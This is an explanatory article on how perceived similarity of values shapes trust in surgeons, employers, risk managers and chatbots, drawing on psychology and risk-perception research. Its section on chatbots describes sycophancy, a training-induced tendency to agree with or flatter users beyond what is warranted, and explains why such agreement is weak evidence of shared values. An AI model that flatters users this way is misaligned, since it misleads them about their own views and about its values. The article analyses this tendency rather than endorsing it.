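# Perceived value similarity as a basis for trust in people and AI

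## What trust, values and similarity mean here

Perceived value similarity is how closely a person believes another's values match their own. It matters most when people have to rely on someone whose work they cannot judge, because they tend to favour whoever seems to care about the same things. Psychologists first studied this tendency between people, then between the public and managers of hazardous technologies, and more recently between people and machines.

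A patient has a benign tumour beside the ear, pressed against the nerve that moves one side of the face. Two surgeons, Dr Hall and Dr Lund, offer to operate. They trained at the same hospital, have done the operation about equally often and have the same results. The patient cannot read the scans or assess surgical technique. Hall talks mostly about removing the whole tumour so that it never grows back. Lund asks about the patient's job, learns that he teaches, and says she would rather leave a sliver of tumour behind than risk a paralysed face. The patient feels the same way and chooses Lund.

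Partway through the operation, Lund may find the tumour stuck to the nerve more tightly than it looked on the scan. She will then have to decide how much of the tumour to leave, and she cannot ask the patient what he wants because he is unconscious. Afterwards, he will have few ways to tell whether she decided well.

### Trust, confidence and reliance

Trust is willingness to rely on another because of what their values and intentions seem to be. The patient trusts Lund because of what she seems to want for him. Confidence is willingness to rely on another because of past performance or safeguards. The patient is equally confident in both surgeons because they have the same record and answer to the same licensing board. People use "trust" for both attitudes in everyday speech, but Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) distinguish them in their title, *Trust in motives, trust in competence*.

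Safeguards can carry a great deal of weight by themselves. Cvetkovich and Winter (2007), in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, give air travel as an example: most passengers board without a thought for the pilot's character, because safety rules and crew training assure them. They start to scrutinise the people around them when those assurances seem to have failed. The auction site eBay had to build assurances from nothing so that strangers would deal with one another, and it did so with buyers' ratings of sellers and escrow accounts that release the money only once the buyer is satisfied. (Cvetkovich and Winter call all such conditions "relational assurances" and keep "confidence" for the track record alone. One word for both is simpler, since neither depends on what the other party cares about.)

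Reliance is acting on another's advice or decision, whatever the reason and however much trust the person reports. The patient relies on Lund when he signs the consent form. He would rely on her just as much if he thought her a careerist but she were the only surgeon within three hundred miles. Twyman and colleagues stress that someone may deny trusting an adviser and still follow the advice. They call the weight a person gives to advice "revealed trust", but by the definitions above it is reliance, because the weight alone does not show why the person gave it. An experiment that records only whether people follow advice therefore measures reliance, and cannot support a conclusion about trust without further evidence.

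Philosophers draw a related distinction between trust and mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's test, which is how it is appropriate to react when things go wrong. Someone may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Baier explains the difference by saying that people who trust others count on their goodwill. Katherine Hawley explains it by commitment instead. In her example, a colleague always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. You may come to rely on the food, but the colleague never promised it, so packing less wouldn't betray you.

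Goodwill may also not be enough for trust. Karen Jones points out that we can expect someone to be reliably kind to us and still not trust them, because their kindness may not reflect the values that matter to us. Hall, for example, could mean well and be convinced that the kindest thing is to get every last cell. Some philosophers have concluded that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests.

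Jones held that machinery can only be relied on and that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). That leaves open whether a chatbot is an agent. Studies of how people behave don't need to answer this question, because trust as defined above depends on what the truster takes the other's values and intentions to be, and people can attribute values to a program whether or not it has any.

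### Salient values, and the evidence for them

The patient is concerned with Lund's salient values, meaning the goals and means she thinks should guide the matter at hand, rather than her values in general. She may vote for a party he dislikes and belong to a religion he finds absurd, but neither need bother him as her patient. Cvetkovich and Winter include in the term a person's understanding of what the problem is, what the options are and what is likely to follow from each. So two surgeons can both sincerely put the patient first and still differ in salient values, if one sees the job as removing a tumour and the other sees it as protecting the face next to it. Honesty about one's motives is often a salient value too, so a surgeon who seemed to be hiding a financial interest in one procedure would look dissimilar for that reason alone.

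In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) define social trust as willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. Under the salient value similarity (SVS) model, people trust these decision-makers because they judge their salient values to be similar to their own. The later trust, confidence and cooperation (TCC) model keeps trust based on values and adds confidence based on performance, and both lead to cooperation.

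The SVS model concerns judged similarity. Perceived value similarity is the patient's belief about how closely his values match Lund's, and actual value similarity is how closely they match when measured independently of that belief. The patient may overestimate or underestimate the match. For example, Lund may say the same reassuring things to every patient, and Hall, who is merely blunt, may be the one who would have stopped cutting in time.

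The patient infers Lund's values from a value-similarity cue, which is anything observable, such as a stated opinion, a choice or a tone of voice, from which people infer shared values. Some cues are much better evidence than others. A diagnostic cue is one that agents who share the values show much more often than agents who do not. How much a cue should change the patient's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

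odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (chance of the cue if the surgeon shares his values ÷ chance of the cue if she does not)

Suppose half of all surgeons share a patient's priorities, and 90% of those surgeons ask patients about their work. Suppose 80% of the other surgeons ask too, because medical schools teach it. The ratio is then 90 to 80, so hearing the question should raise the patient's estimate that his surgeon shares his priorities from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose 60% of the surgeons who share his priorities can describe a case in which they left tumour behind to spare a nerve, compared with 10% of the rest. Hearing such a story should raise his estimate from 50% to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence always depends on the ratio. Surgeons who share his priorities are more likely to ask about his work than to have such a story, and the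 question may also do more to make him warm to his surgeon, but it is very weak evidence because most other surgeons ask it too.

### Why judgment makes values matter

If the hospital had a written rule to stop cutting when the nerve monitor's signal fell to half its starting level, the patient would need to know very little about Lund's values. The patient might dislike the rule, but he would know when the cutting was supposed to stop, and a reviewer could later check whether the rule was followed by comparing the monitor's recording with the operation notes.

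Without a rule, he has to guess how Lund will weigh a loose fragment of tumour against a fading signal, perhaps while his blood pressure is dropping. He has never seen her face that choice, but he can imagine the situation, ask himself what he would want, and suppose that she will want it too. Shared values seem to justify that last step. Seebauer and Babcicky (2017), in *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, likewise say that similarity supports trust because similar values make it easier to predict how the other party intends to act.

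The guess can be wrong even when the values match. Lund may interpret the facts differently, for good reasons that the patient cannot follow. Or her values may not guide what she does in the moment. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), knowing someone's values makes people feel they know what that person will do, but values guide behaviour mainly when the situation brings them to mind. A surgeon who is two hours behind, for example, may be thinking about the schedule instead of her values.

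The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) surveys a long-running argument among moral philosophers about how far good judgment can be written down. Particularists doubt that morality is best understood in terms of principles. Their main argument is that a consideration can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. If a remark is funny, that is usually a reason to make it, but sometimes a reason to keep quiet. In surgery, complete removal is worth a lot in a patient of thirty, in whom a remnant has decades to grow, but may be worth almost nothing in a patient of ninety. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, wrote that one knows what to do on each occasion "by being a certain kind of person". Generalists such as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that nobody could judge new cases reliably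 unless a limited number of considerations interacted in regular ways. They conclude that principles underlie the skill, even if the skilled person cannot state them.

For the patient, it hardly matters who is right, because he has no set of principles to consult either way. But the argument affects what he and Lund would need to share, because they could agree on a list of what matters and still disagree about how much each item counts today. Shared stated values are therefore a weaker basis for prediction than a shared way of weighing things, which is much harder to observe.

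Rules also support trust between strangers, which shared values cannot easily do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles*, Jonathan Dancy's defence of particularism, discusses Brad Hooker's observation that most people use principles such as "keep your promises" and expect others to follow them. Public trust and reliable mutual expectations depend partly on this. For example, one can lend a neighbour a ladder without knowing much about the neighbour's outlook on life.

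Rules and judgment differ by degree, because most rules take some judgment to apply. "Stop at half the starting signal" leaves a surgeon little to decide, but "Preserve function where possible" leaves almost everything, so a patient whose hospital had adopted it would still have to guess what his surgeon would do. Perceived similarity should matter more when an agent's instructions leave more to judgment. It should matter less where assurances are strong or where people know enough to judge for themselves, as Cvetkovich and Winter argue about trust in general. For example, a retired neurosurgeon in the patient's place would ask Lund about her technique, because he could judge her answer himself.

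### Chatbots, agreement and alignment

Chatbot makers face the same choice between rules and judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Anthropic nonetheless wants Claude to have the values and wisdom to act well in all circumstances. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes this as a bet that training a system to reason about values, and not only to follow guardrails, will prove safer and more durable than racing to release products faster. If the bet succeeds, Claude will handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But its users, like the patient, have to guess how it will weigh a case that nobody has put to it before.

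A chatbot's apparent values depend on how developers train it. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question and mark which is better. Developers typically train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Models now supply some of these judgments themselves. Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude produces several kinds of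 training data, including rankings of possible responses.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Training can cause this unintentionally. The rating stage rewards responses that raters prefer, so to the extent that raters prefer to hear that they are right, training pushes the chatbot towards agreeing with people.

Opinion alignment is a match between the position an AI system argues and the user's own position on that topic. Suppose a woman who would rather keep her father at home asks a chatbot whether to move him into a care home, and it argues for keeping him at home. She may well take this as a sign that the chatbot cares about what she cares about. But if her brother, who favours the care home, asks the same question and gets the opposite advice, the chatbot has matched both of their opinions and cannot share the priorities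 of both. If the chatbot would have agreed with her in any case, the ratio in the arithmetic above is one, and its agreement should not change her estimate of its values.

"Alignment" on its own means that an AI system is disposed to act on the values it is meant to have, including in cases nobody has checked. It differs from opinion alignment, which is only about whether one answer matches one user's opinion. An aligned system will sometimes tell a user that she is mistaken.

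Researchers who study trust in people and machines face two questions that need different evidence. The first is how strongly perceived similarity affects trust. They can test this by varying an agent's apparent values, holding its record constant, and seeing whether people become more willing to rely on it. The second is whether perceived similarity corresponds to actual similarity. Data on how people feel about an agent can't answer this, so researchers have to measure both the person's and the agent's values, or watch what the agent does when acting on those values requires a sacrifice or nobody is checking. For a chatbot, they need to find out whether its agreement with a user reflects stable values or only a tendency to agree.

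## Similarity as a source of liking and trust, 1961 to 1995

Psychologists studied how similarity affects liking before they studied how it affects trust. Finkel and Baumeister, in a history of attraction research, trace the modern field to two publications from 1961. In one, Theodore Newcomb reported a field study of how people become acquainted. In the other, Donn Byrne reported a laboratory study in which participants gave their opinion of a fictitious person.

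### Byrne's invented strangers

Byrne's participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes. Later, each read a questionnaire supposedly filled in by a stranger and rated that person. The experimenters had made up the stranger's answers so they could control how often the stranger agreed with the participant.

*Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, a paper from the same line of research, describes one version in detail. The experimenters told students that the study was about how accurately people judge one another. Each student learned something about another undergraduate of the same sex, then rated that undergraduate's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. The experimenters were really interested in two further ratings, each on a seven-point scale: how much the student expected to like the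 other person, and how much the student would like to work with him or her. The sum of these two ratings was an attraction score between 2 and 14.

Over many experiments, Byrne found that attraction rose in a straight line with the share of attitudes in common:

attraction = k + m × (attitudes in common ÷ attitudes shown)

The constant k is the score of a stranger who disagrees about everything, and m is the number of points that complete agreement adds. Because the formula uses the proportion of topics agreed on rather than the number, people should like a stranger who agrees on 6 topics out of 8 better than one who agrees on 12 out of 24.

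The experimenters set the level of agreement, so liking could not have caused it, whereas among existing friends it might have. But the participants knew almost nothing else about the stranger and had nothing to lose. The part of the attraction score closest to trust was how much they wanted to work with the stranger, and none of them had to give the stranger any work.

Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel repeated one of these experiments face to face. Participants' attraction to the other person depended on whether that person seemed to like them, not on whether the two agreed. Researchers who later replicated the experiment attributed this result to its narrow range of agreement. With a wider range, both agreement and being liked affected attraction, even in a live meeting. Being liked may still have the stronger effect. When thirty people read about four invented strangers, who either approved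 of them or didn't and agreed with them about everything or nothing, approval affected attraction more than agreement did.

Similarity can also affect how people judge performance. In another experiment, observers watched someone attempt a task in which wrong answers supposedly brought an electric shock. All the observers saw the same scripted performance, but those who shared the person's attitudes and felt drawn to them rated it more favourably. So perceived similarity may raise confidence as well as trust, and when someone says they trust a person because "she has a good record", their judgment of her record may partly reflect how like-minded she seems.

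### Why agreement might produce liking

Byrne's own explanation was that agreement is rewarding because it validates one's views. Few people can prove that their opinions on religion or child-rearing are sensible, so it is pleasant to find that someone else holds them too. The pleasant feeling then attaches to the person who caused it. On this account attitudes are only one kind of reward among many, and the same straight line should hold for all of them:

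attraction = k + m × (weighted rewards ÷ weighted rewards and punishments together)

A compliment simply has a larger weight than a shared opinion, which would explain why approval beat agreement in the experiment with thirty people. (Byrne did not pretend to have planned all this. Byrne (1997), in *An Overview (and Underview) of Research and Theory within the Attraction Paradigm*, puts the history of such a programme down partly to "sheer luck, and semi-delusional tenacity".)

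*A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) contrasts Byrne's account with an information-processing one, in which people treat a stranger's answers as evidence of what the stranger is like. Someone who values thrift and sees that a stranger does too may infer that the stranger is responsible, and may expect to get on well with them and to be liked in return. Icek Ajzen argued in 1974 that similarity itself might do very little to produce liking. People usually think well of their own attitudes, so a stranger who shares them seems to have good qualities, and people like good qualities in anyone.

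Ajzen's argument is the more troubling of the two for trust. If people respond to apparent goodness, someone who says "she shares my values" may mean only "she has values I admire", and a person could admire a doctor's patience without being patient. To separate similarity from apparent goodness, an experimenter has to include strangers who are admirable but different from the participant, or similar in some way that the participant isn't proud of.

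Milton Rosenbaum proposed in 1986 that disagreement reduces liking but agreement doesn't increase it. Comparing an agreeing stranger with a disagreeing one can't test this, because either agreement or disagreement could cause the difference in liking. Rosenbaum therefore added strangers whose attitudes participants did not know, and participants liked them about as much as strangers who agreed. But people tend to assume agreement when they know nothing about someone's attitudes, so these strangers were not a neutral baseline. In 1989 Byrne and two colleagues used a design that needed no baseline. They held the number of disagreements fixed and found that liking rose when they added agreements.

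Disagreement nonetheless has a negative effect of its own. Mallinas, Crawford and Cole (2018), in *Political Opposites Do Not Attract*, found that people grew more uncomfortable with others after learning that their ideologies differed. The subject of the disagreement seems to matter too. In research on same-race pairs, members of racial minorities felt less positive towards a friend or partner who disagreed with them about racial issues, while White participants did not. The minority participants also reported caring more about those issues.

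If people assume that someone agrees with them until they learn otherwise, that person can keep their goodwill just by not voicing disagreement. This silence is a very poor sign of shared values, because people who don't share them can keep quiet too.

### Actual and perceived similarity

In Byrne's experiments, participants read the stranger's answers, so perceived similarity followed the level of agreement the experimenters had set. Outside the laboratory, perceived and actual similarity can differ. *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008) pooled laboratory and field studies to compare how well each predicted liking. Actual similarity predicted liking when participants never met the other person, predicted it less strongly after a short interaction, and did not reliably predict it in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted liking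 in all three settings.

At one speed-dating event, too, perceived similarity predicted romantic liking but actual similarity did not. Participants met about twelve people for four minutes each, and researchers calculated both kinds of similarity from questionnaires completed before the event and after each date. Perceived similarity predicted liking far less strongly when the questions concerned specific traits than when they asked about similarity in general.

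That last detail suggests that a general sense of being alike may partly be a result of liking. Someone who has enjoyed a conversation may conclude "we're so similar" without having any particular trait in mind. Closeness can also create actual similarity. *Attitude Alignment in Close Relationships* (Davis and Rusbult, 2001) reports three experiments in which partners tended to shift their attitudes towards each other, more so when their differences were salient. A correlation between perceived similarity and liking among couples could therefore reflect influence in either direction, whereas Byrne's design rules out an effect of liking on similarity.

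Even so, the comparison supports a fairly definite conclusion that liking depends on perceived rather than actual similarity. People can respond only to similarity that they notice or imagine. Actual similarity appears to have a strong effect among strangers in the laboratory because experimenters show it to participants on paper. It loses that advantage when people have to infer it from a conversation, and a false impression of similarity can then produce as much liking as a true one.

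Actual similarity could still matter for how relationships turn out later, but the evidence for this in couples is not strong. PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* reports on a review of actual and perceived similarity in which sharing a personality, interests or background had only a modest and inconsistent link with better relationships.

### Clashing values and the limits of rules

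Organisations often respond to a breakdown of trust with formal rules and contracts, which often fail to restore it. Management researchers came to similarity by trying to explain this failure. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) divided trust into reliability at a particular task and value congruence, which means that a person's beliefs and values are compatible with those of the organisation. They argued that legalistic remedies address doubts about reliability but not concerns about values.

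Suppose a childminder keeps arriving late. The parents can write a penalty into her contract, and if she then arrives on time, they have little left to worry about. Now suppose she is punctual but believes that crying babies should learn to settle themselves, which the parents think is cruel. They can forbid her to leave the baby crying, but they will still wonder how she handles feeding, naps and tantrums, because they object to her outlook and the contract covers only one application of it.

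Sitkin and Roth illustrated their theory with employers' responses to staff who had HIV or AIDS. A company policy can address whether an employee is fit to work and what precautions are needed, but it doesn't change the mind of a co-worker who takes the illness as a sign of a way of life he condemns. A diagnosis is a very poor guide to anyone's values, so the co-worker's distrust could rest on an imagined conflict of values, and a policy about precautions still wouldn't remove it.

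Rules may even make distrust worse. The sociologist Joel Podolny, summarising Sitkin and Roth, says that impersonal and binding remedies exacerbate distrust when it comes from a difference in values. Some researchers who study contracts between firms similarly worry that safeguards create bad feeling towards the partner and get in the way of trust. Others reply that contracts are useful where trust is missing, because they protect each side against opportunism and so make the exchange possible. These positions can be reconciled, because a contract can secure reliance without producing trust, much as eBay's seller ratings let strangers trade without learning anything about each other's values. Sitkin and Roth's case is an illustration and can't show how often rules fail, but their distinction explains why the original suspicion can remain even when people follow a rule exactly.

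### Integrity as acceptable principles

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) that employees would need something besides similarity as a basis for trusting one another. They cited a projection that minorities would grow from 17% of the American workforce in the late 1980s to over 25% by 2000, so colleagues would have less shared background. Teams that managed themselves would also have less supervision.

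Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being predictable isn't enough to earn trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't want to bring him any.

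On their model, three perceived qualities make someone trustworthy. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster in particular, as a mentor does who helps a junior colleague for no reward. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. (Willingness to rely on someone because of ability alone would count here as confidence, so Mayer and colleagues use "trust" more broadly.)

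The definition of integrity requires both that a person follow a set of principles and that the truster find those principles acceptable. A manager who announces admirable principles but ignores them lacks integrity, and so does one who follows the principle of making money at all costs, unless the truster approves of that principle. Mayer and colleagues regard Sitkin and Roth's value congruence as a similar but narrower idea, because it compares a person with an organisation's culture, whereas integrity depends on the individual truster's judgment.

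"Acceptable" is also a weaker condition than "the same". An atheist may gladly let a Quaker keep her accounts because he refuses on religious grounds to lie. She rejects his reasons but approves of his principle. Similarity thus returns to the theory in a weaker form, in which colleagues don't need a common background but must each find the other's principles acceptable. A low integrity score is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that the truster dislikes someone's principles or doubts that the person follows them.

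Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship. A new employee can learn from others whether a manager keeps her word, but has not yet dealt with her enough to know whether she cares about him. They proposed this for others to test. Their proposition implies that people rely most on judging someone's principles when they have the least first-hand evidence about that person. In the same year, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich published a book arguing that trust in institutions most people never deal with directly is based on shared values.

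### How much of value congruence runs through trust

*The Value of Value Congruence* (Edwards and Cable, 2009) later analysed 918 survey responses from employees of four water treatment agencies. Employees rated how important eight things were to them, including pay, security, altruism and autonomy, and how important each was at their organisation. The study therefore measured perceived similarity, with no independent check on what the agencies valued. It estimated how far these ratings predicted job satisfaction, identification with the employer and intention to stay through each of four routes, one of which was trust. The figures below are averages over the eight values. They show the predicted change in each outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation change in a combined score for the employee's and the organisation's values.

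| Route | Job satisfaction | Identification | Intention to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | .29 | .23 | .21 |
| Communication | .14 | .10 | .10 |
| Liking among colleagues | .08 | .08 | .06 |
| Predictability | .01 | .03 | .01 |

The effect through trust is two to three times as large as the effect through either communication or liking. The rows overlap because good communication can increase trust, and that effect is then counted in both rows, so their sum overstates the total. With the overlap counted once, the average coefficients imply a combined effect on job satisfaction of about .37, roughly three quarters of which passes through trust at some point.

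The very small figures for predictability seem to count against the idea that shared values create trust by making others easier to predict, but the questions were about whether employees could foresee what would happen in the organisation, not how particular people would behave. An employee may not know whether the agency will reorganise next year and still have a good idea of how her manager would treat her if it did.

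Trust was also higher when employee and organisation both rated a value as important than when both rated it as unimportant, although the match is equally close in each case. In simple correlations, trust in the employer was almost unrelated to employees' own values (between −.01 and .10), but correlated between .35 and .56 with the values they saw in the organisation. The strongest correlations were for autonomy, altruism, relationships and security. Employees seem to trust an employer they think holds these values largely because they are good values for an employer to hold. Ajzen suspected something similar of Byrne's strangers.

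Edwards and Cable also collected all their answers in a single survey. They acknowledge that some effects could run in different directions than their model assumes. An employee who already trusts her employer may describe its values more favorably on a questionnaire.

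## The salient value similarity model and its tests, from 1995

Earle and Cvetkovich wanted to explain how people come to trust or distrust an agency they know almost nothing about. They thought that most people go by whether the agency seems to think as they do, because few know enough to reach a judgment by reasoning.

Suppose the US Forest Service plans a prescribed burn near a Californian village, deliberately lighting a fire to clear brush that could feed a wildfire. A woman who lives there can't judge the wind forecast or the agency's plan. On the SVS model, the problem first makes some of her values salient, so she thinks about her house and her son's asthma. She then infers what the Forest Service cares about, perhaps from a ranger's remarks at a public meeting or from her beliefs about federal officials, and compares that with what she cares about. If the ranger seemed worried about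 smoke and houses too, she trusts the agency and accepts the risk of being wrong about it. If he talked only about timber, she distrusts it. Her trust or distrust then affects how dangerous and how beneficial she thinks the burn is, and whether she supports it.

The problem determines which values are salient, so she could trust the same agency on one matter and distrust it on another. If the ranger had come to announce a parking fee, she would have thought about who can afford to visit the forest and might have decided that he didn't share her values.

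People may decide whether to trust someone in a few seconds. Psychologists often distinguish fast, effortless and mostly unconscious thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, in which people follow rules and can explain their steps. Cvetkovich assigns trust mainly to the fast kind and classes it as a social emotion, like fear or happiness. People often can't explain why they trust someone except in very general terms. They are satisfied if the judgment feels right and makes sense to them, whereas a deliberate judgment has to fit outside evidence. In a 2004 study, Earle had people think aloud about a statement on climate change, and those who trusted the person making it made fewer comments. Trust may have spared them the effort of thinking, although people also tend to have more to say when they disagree.

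Cvetkovich also connects trust with group membership. People need help and information from others, but someone would soon take advantage of a person who relied on everybody. Trusting members of one's own group, who are under the same obligation in return, is a compromise that takes little effort. On this view, people recognise members of their group partly by seeing that they share their values. The group need not be ethnic. Winter and Cvetkovich (2008), in *Southwesterners’ views of threatened and endangered species management*, found that perceived similarity of values predicted trust in the Forest Service better than gender, ethnic group, concern about the issue or knowledge of it.

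If people infer values this quickly, trust need not take long to build. A ranger who expresses villagers' values at a public meeting could gain their trust in one evening, even if he is insincere. Morton Deutsch concluded in 1958 that trust develops slowly, and writers on risk have often repeated this conclusion, but his participants had so little contact that they had almost no basis for inferring one another's values.

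### Asking people about similarity

Researchers usually measure perceived similarity with a few statements like those Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth used in 2000. In a 2004 postal survey, for example, 532 landowners in rural Colorado rated five statements about the Forest Service and forest fires from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three were that the agency "shares similar values as me", "thinks in a similar way as me" and "takes similar actions as I would", and the other two concerned its opinions and goals. The average ratings were between 4.5 and 4.9, slightly towards agreement. Researchers have since used similar statements to ask people about AI agents.

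The questions mention forest fires to capture salient values rather than values in general, but none of them names a value. A landowner can agree with all five without knowing whether the agency puts houses before trees. The answers also had an internal consistency of .96 out of a maximum of 1, so most people were probably giving a single overall impression five times. As at the speed-dating event, a general sense of similarity may partly reflect liking, in this case for the Forest Service.

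The statement about similar actions causes another problem. Someone who approves of prescribed burning will naturally agree that an agency that burns brush is doing what she would do, so when researchers find that similarity "predicts" approval, they have partly measured the same opinion twice.

Siegrist and colleagues asked students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They proposed that shared values lead to trust in the people and institutions responsible for a technology, and that trust leads people to see more benefit and less risk in it. This model fitted the students' answers about all three technologies very well.

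They also used it to explain why people who think a technology is useful tend to think it is safe too, even though useful technologies aren't necessarily safe. A pesticide that kills more insects may well be more poisonous to everything else. But if trust in the regulators raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk, people who see more benefit will tend to see less risk. For instance, if trust correlated at .5 with perceived benefit and at −.5 with perceived risk, that alone would produce a correlation of −.25 between the two. The link between benefit and risk should then shrink among people with the same level of trust, and it did among the Zurich students. However, a general fondness for pesticides could produce the same pattern if it also made people trust the regulators.

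Trust can make a hazard seem smaller or larger, depending on who is trusted. Seebauer and Babcicky found that people who trusted their local government more thought their municipality less at risk of flooding (a coefficient of −.41), but people who trusted the volunteers in the emergency services more thought it slightly more at risk (.16). The most likely reason is that officials build flood defences and reassure people, while volunteers pump out cellars and warn them, and people adopt the view of the danger held by those they trust.

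### Forest users and the Forest Service

The most detailed work on the model concerns the Forest Service. In southern California, protecting a rare species can mean closing a trail or a campsite, so forest users disagree about what the national forests are for. Cvetkovich and Winter (2002), in *Social Trust and the Management of Threatened and Endangered Species*, surveyed 127 people who lived near these forests or used them. Trust in the agency was high among those who believed it shared their values and low among those who believed it didn't. The most trusting tended to think species protection should come first and that the agency consistently put it first. The least trusting thought forests should serve human needs.

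In focus groups, however, participants kept raising something that the model had left out, which was whether the agency acted on the values it seemed to hold. Cvetkovich and Winter (2003), in *Trust and social representations of the management of threatened and endangered species*, distinguished four patterns:

| Does the agency share my values? | Does it act on them? | Are its failures excusable? | Result |
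|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Doesn't arise | Distrust |
| Yes | Not always | No | Some distrust |
| Yes | Not always | Yes | Trust |
| Yes | Yes | Doesn't arise | Trust |

The SVS model predicts the first and last rows. The people in the middle rows all wanted species protection to come first and believed that the Forest Service did too, but thought that it sometimes failed to act accordingly. Some blamed tight budgets or political pressure and still trusted the agency. Others held the agency responsible for giving in to the same pressures and distrusted it, though less than people who thought its values were wrong.

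Excusing a failure is often sensible. If Congress cuts the budget so far that any agency would have to stop counting toads, stopping is no evidence about an agency's values, because even one that cares about toads would stop. If the agency had money for toads and spent it on car parks, the failure is much stronger evidence. Most forest users don't see the accounts, however, and someone who already trusts the Forest Service may be readier to believe that it had no choice. In that case the excuse is a result of the trust and can't explain it.

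The two researchers then asked larger, representative samples in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico about consistency and excuses by telephone. They tested how well the answers predicted people's evaluations of the agency's practices, meaning how effective people thought the practices were and how much they approved of them. Each coefficient below is the predicted difference in evaluation, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that question but answer the other two the same way.

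| Issue | Perceived similarity | Inconsistency between values and actions | Legitimacy of the inconsistency | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered species | .43 | −.27 | .16 | 54% |
| Wildfires | .44 | −.29 | .17 | 58% |

Similarity had the largest coefficient on both issues. Its coefficient was positive in every state, ranging from .37 for wildfires to .54 for endangered species, both in New Mexico. People's views of the agency's conduct also mattered. If two people are equally convinced that the Forest Service shares their values on endangered species, but one sees inconsistency a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below it, their predicted evaluations differ by more than half a standard deviation.

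These equations link perceived similarity to approval of an agency's practices but don't include trust, so evidence that trust connects the two has to come from elsewhere. In *Trust mediates conservation-related behaviors*, Winter and Cvetkovich (2010) reviewed four studies of endangered species on forest land. People who trusted the Forest Service were more receptive to its messages about risks to habitat, more accepting of its actions to address those risks and more willing to take part in conservation.

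Most people in the telephone surveys had no particular experience of the agency's work, so Winter and Cvetkovich also held ten sessions with 89 people from communities surrounded by the San Bernardino National Forest. Fire had forced 70% of them to evacuate their homes at some point. On eight-point scales, they gave the Forest Service an average of 6.6 for sharing their values about fire, but 5.9 for trust. When asked how often it acted consistently with their values, goals and views, about a third chose "usually" and a quarter "sometimes". This fits the idea that people can believe an agency shares their values and still not fully trust it because of its record. These participants weren't typical residents, though. The researchers recruited them partly through fire-safety councils and a Forest Service mailing list, and 93% had been to a public meeting about wildfire.

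### Good news and bad news

Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad news provokes stronger feelings than good news, and people find it more credible and more revealing. On Slovic's account, this asymmetry does not depend on how much someone already trusted a manager. Under the SVS model, prior trust should matter because people interpret a manager's actions in light of what they already believe about the manager's values.

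Cvetkovich, Siegrist and two colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving people good or bad news about managers of nuclear power plants and of food production. Overall, bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it, as Slovic had argued. But good news raised trust more when people already trusted the manager, and bad news lowered it more when they already distrusted the manager, so existing trust and distrust tended to reinforce themselves. Similarly, in 2004 both George W. Bush's re-election website and his opponent, John Kerry, recommended Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack*, a book about the Bush administration, apparently because Bush's campaign thought it showed a decisive leader and Kerry thought it showed an impulsive one.

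Later research suggested that both effects may come from expectation. People expect bad news about a nuclear plant, and about anyone they distrust, and news that fits their expectations affects them more. If people were simply learning from the news, surprising news ought to affect them more. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely that a plant manager puts safety first, and another thinks it 20% likely. Both then hear a piece of good news that is three times as likely if the manager does put safety first. The first person's estimate should rise to about 92% by Bayes' rule, and the second's to about 43%, so the distrustful person should change her mind more. In the experiments, trust rose less among the distrustful. If trust ratings are at all like these percentages, distrustful people must have given the news less weight, perhaps because they suspected it was public relations.

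That can be reasonable, since a dishonest manager would put out good news too. But it makes a mistaken first impression hard to correct, because someone who wrongly decides in the first few minutes that a manager shares her values will tend to excuse the evidence against him. Researchers don't know how many disappointments it takes to overcome this, because they generally measured trust right after a single news item, often about something that didn't affect the participants personally.

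In related experiments, news about a manager's policies changed trust more than news about a single event. This is reasonable, because a policy is a better guide to what the manager will do next than one event, which can be bad luck. In another experiment, people read short texts about farmers that were written to look like news items. The effect of a text on trust depended partly on how similar people thought farmers' values were to their own.

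### Whether knowledge replaces trust

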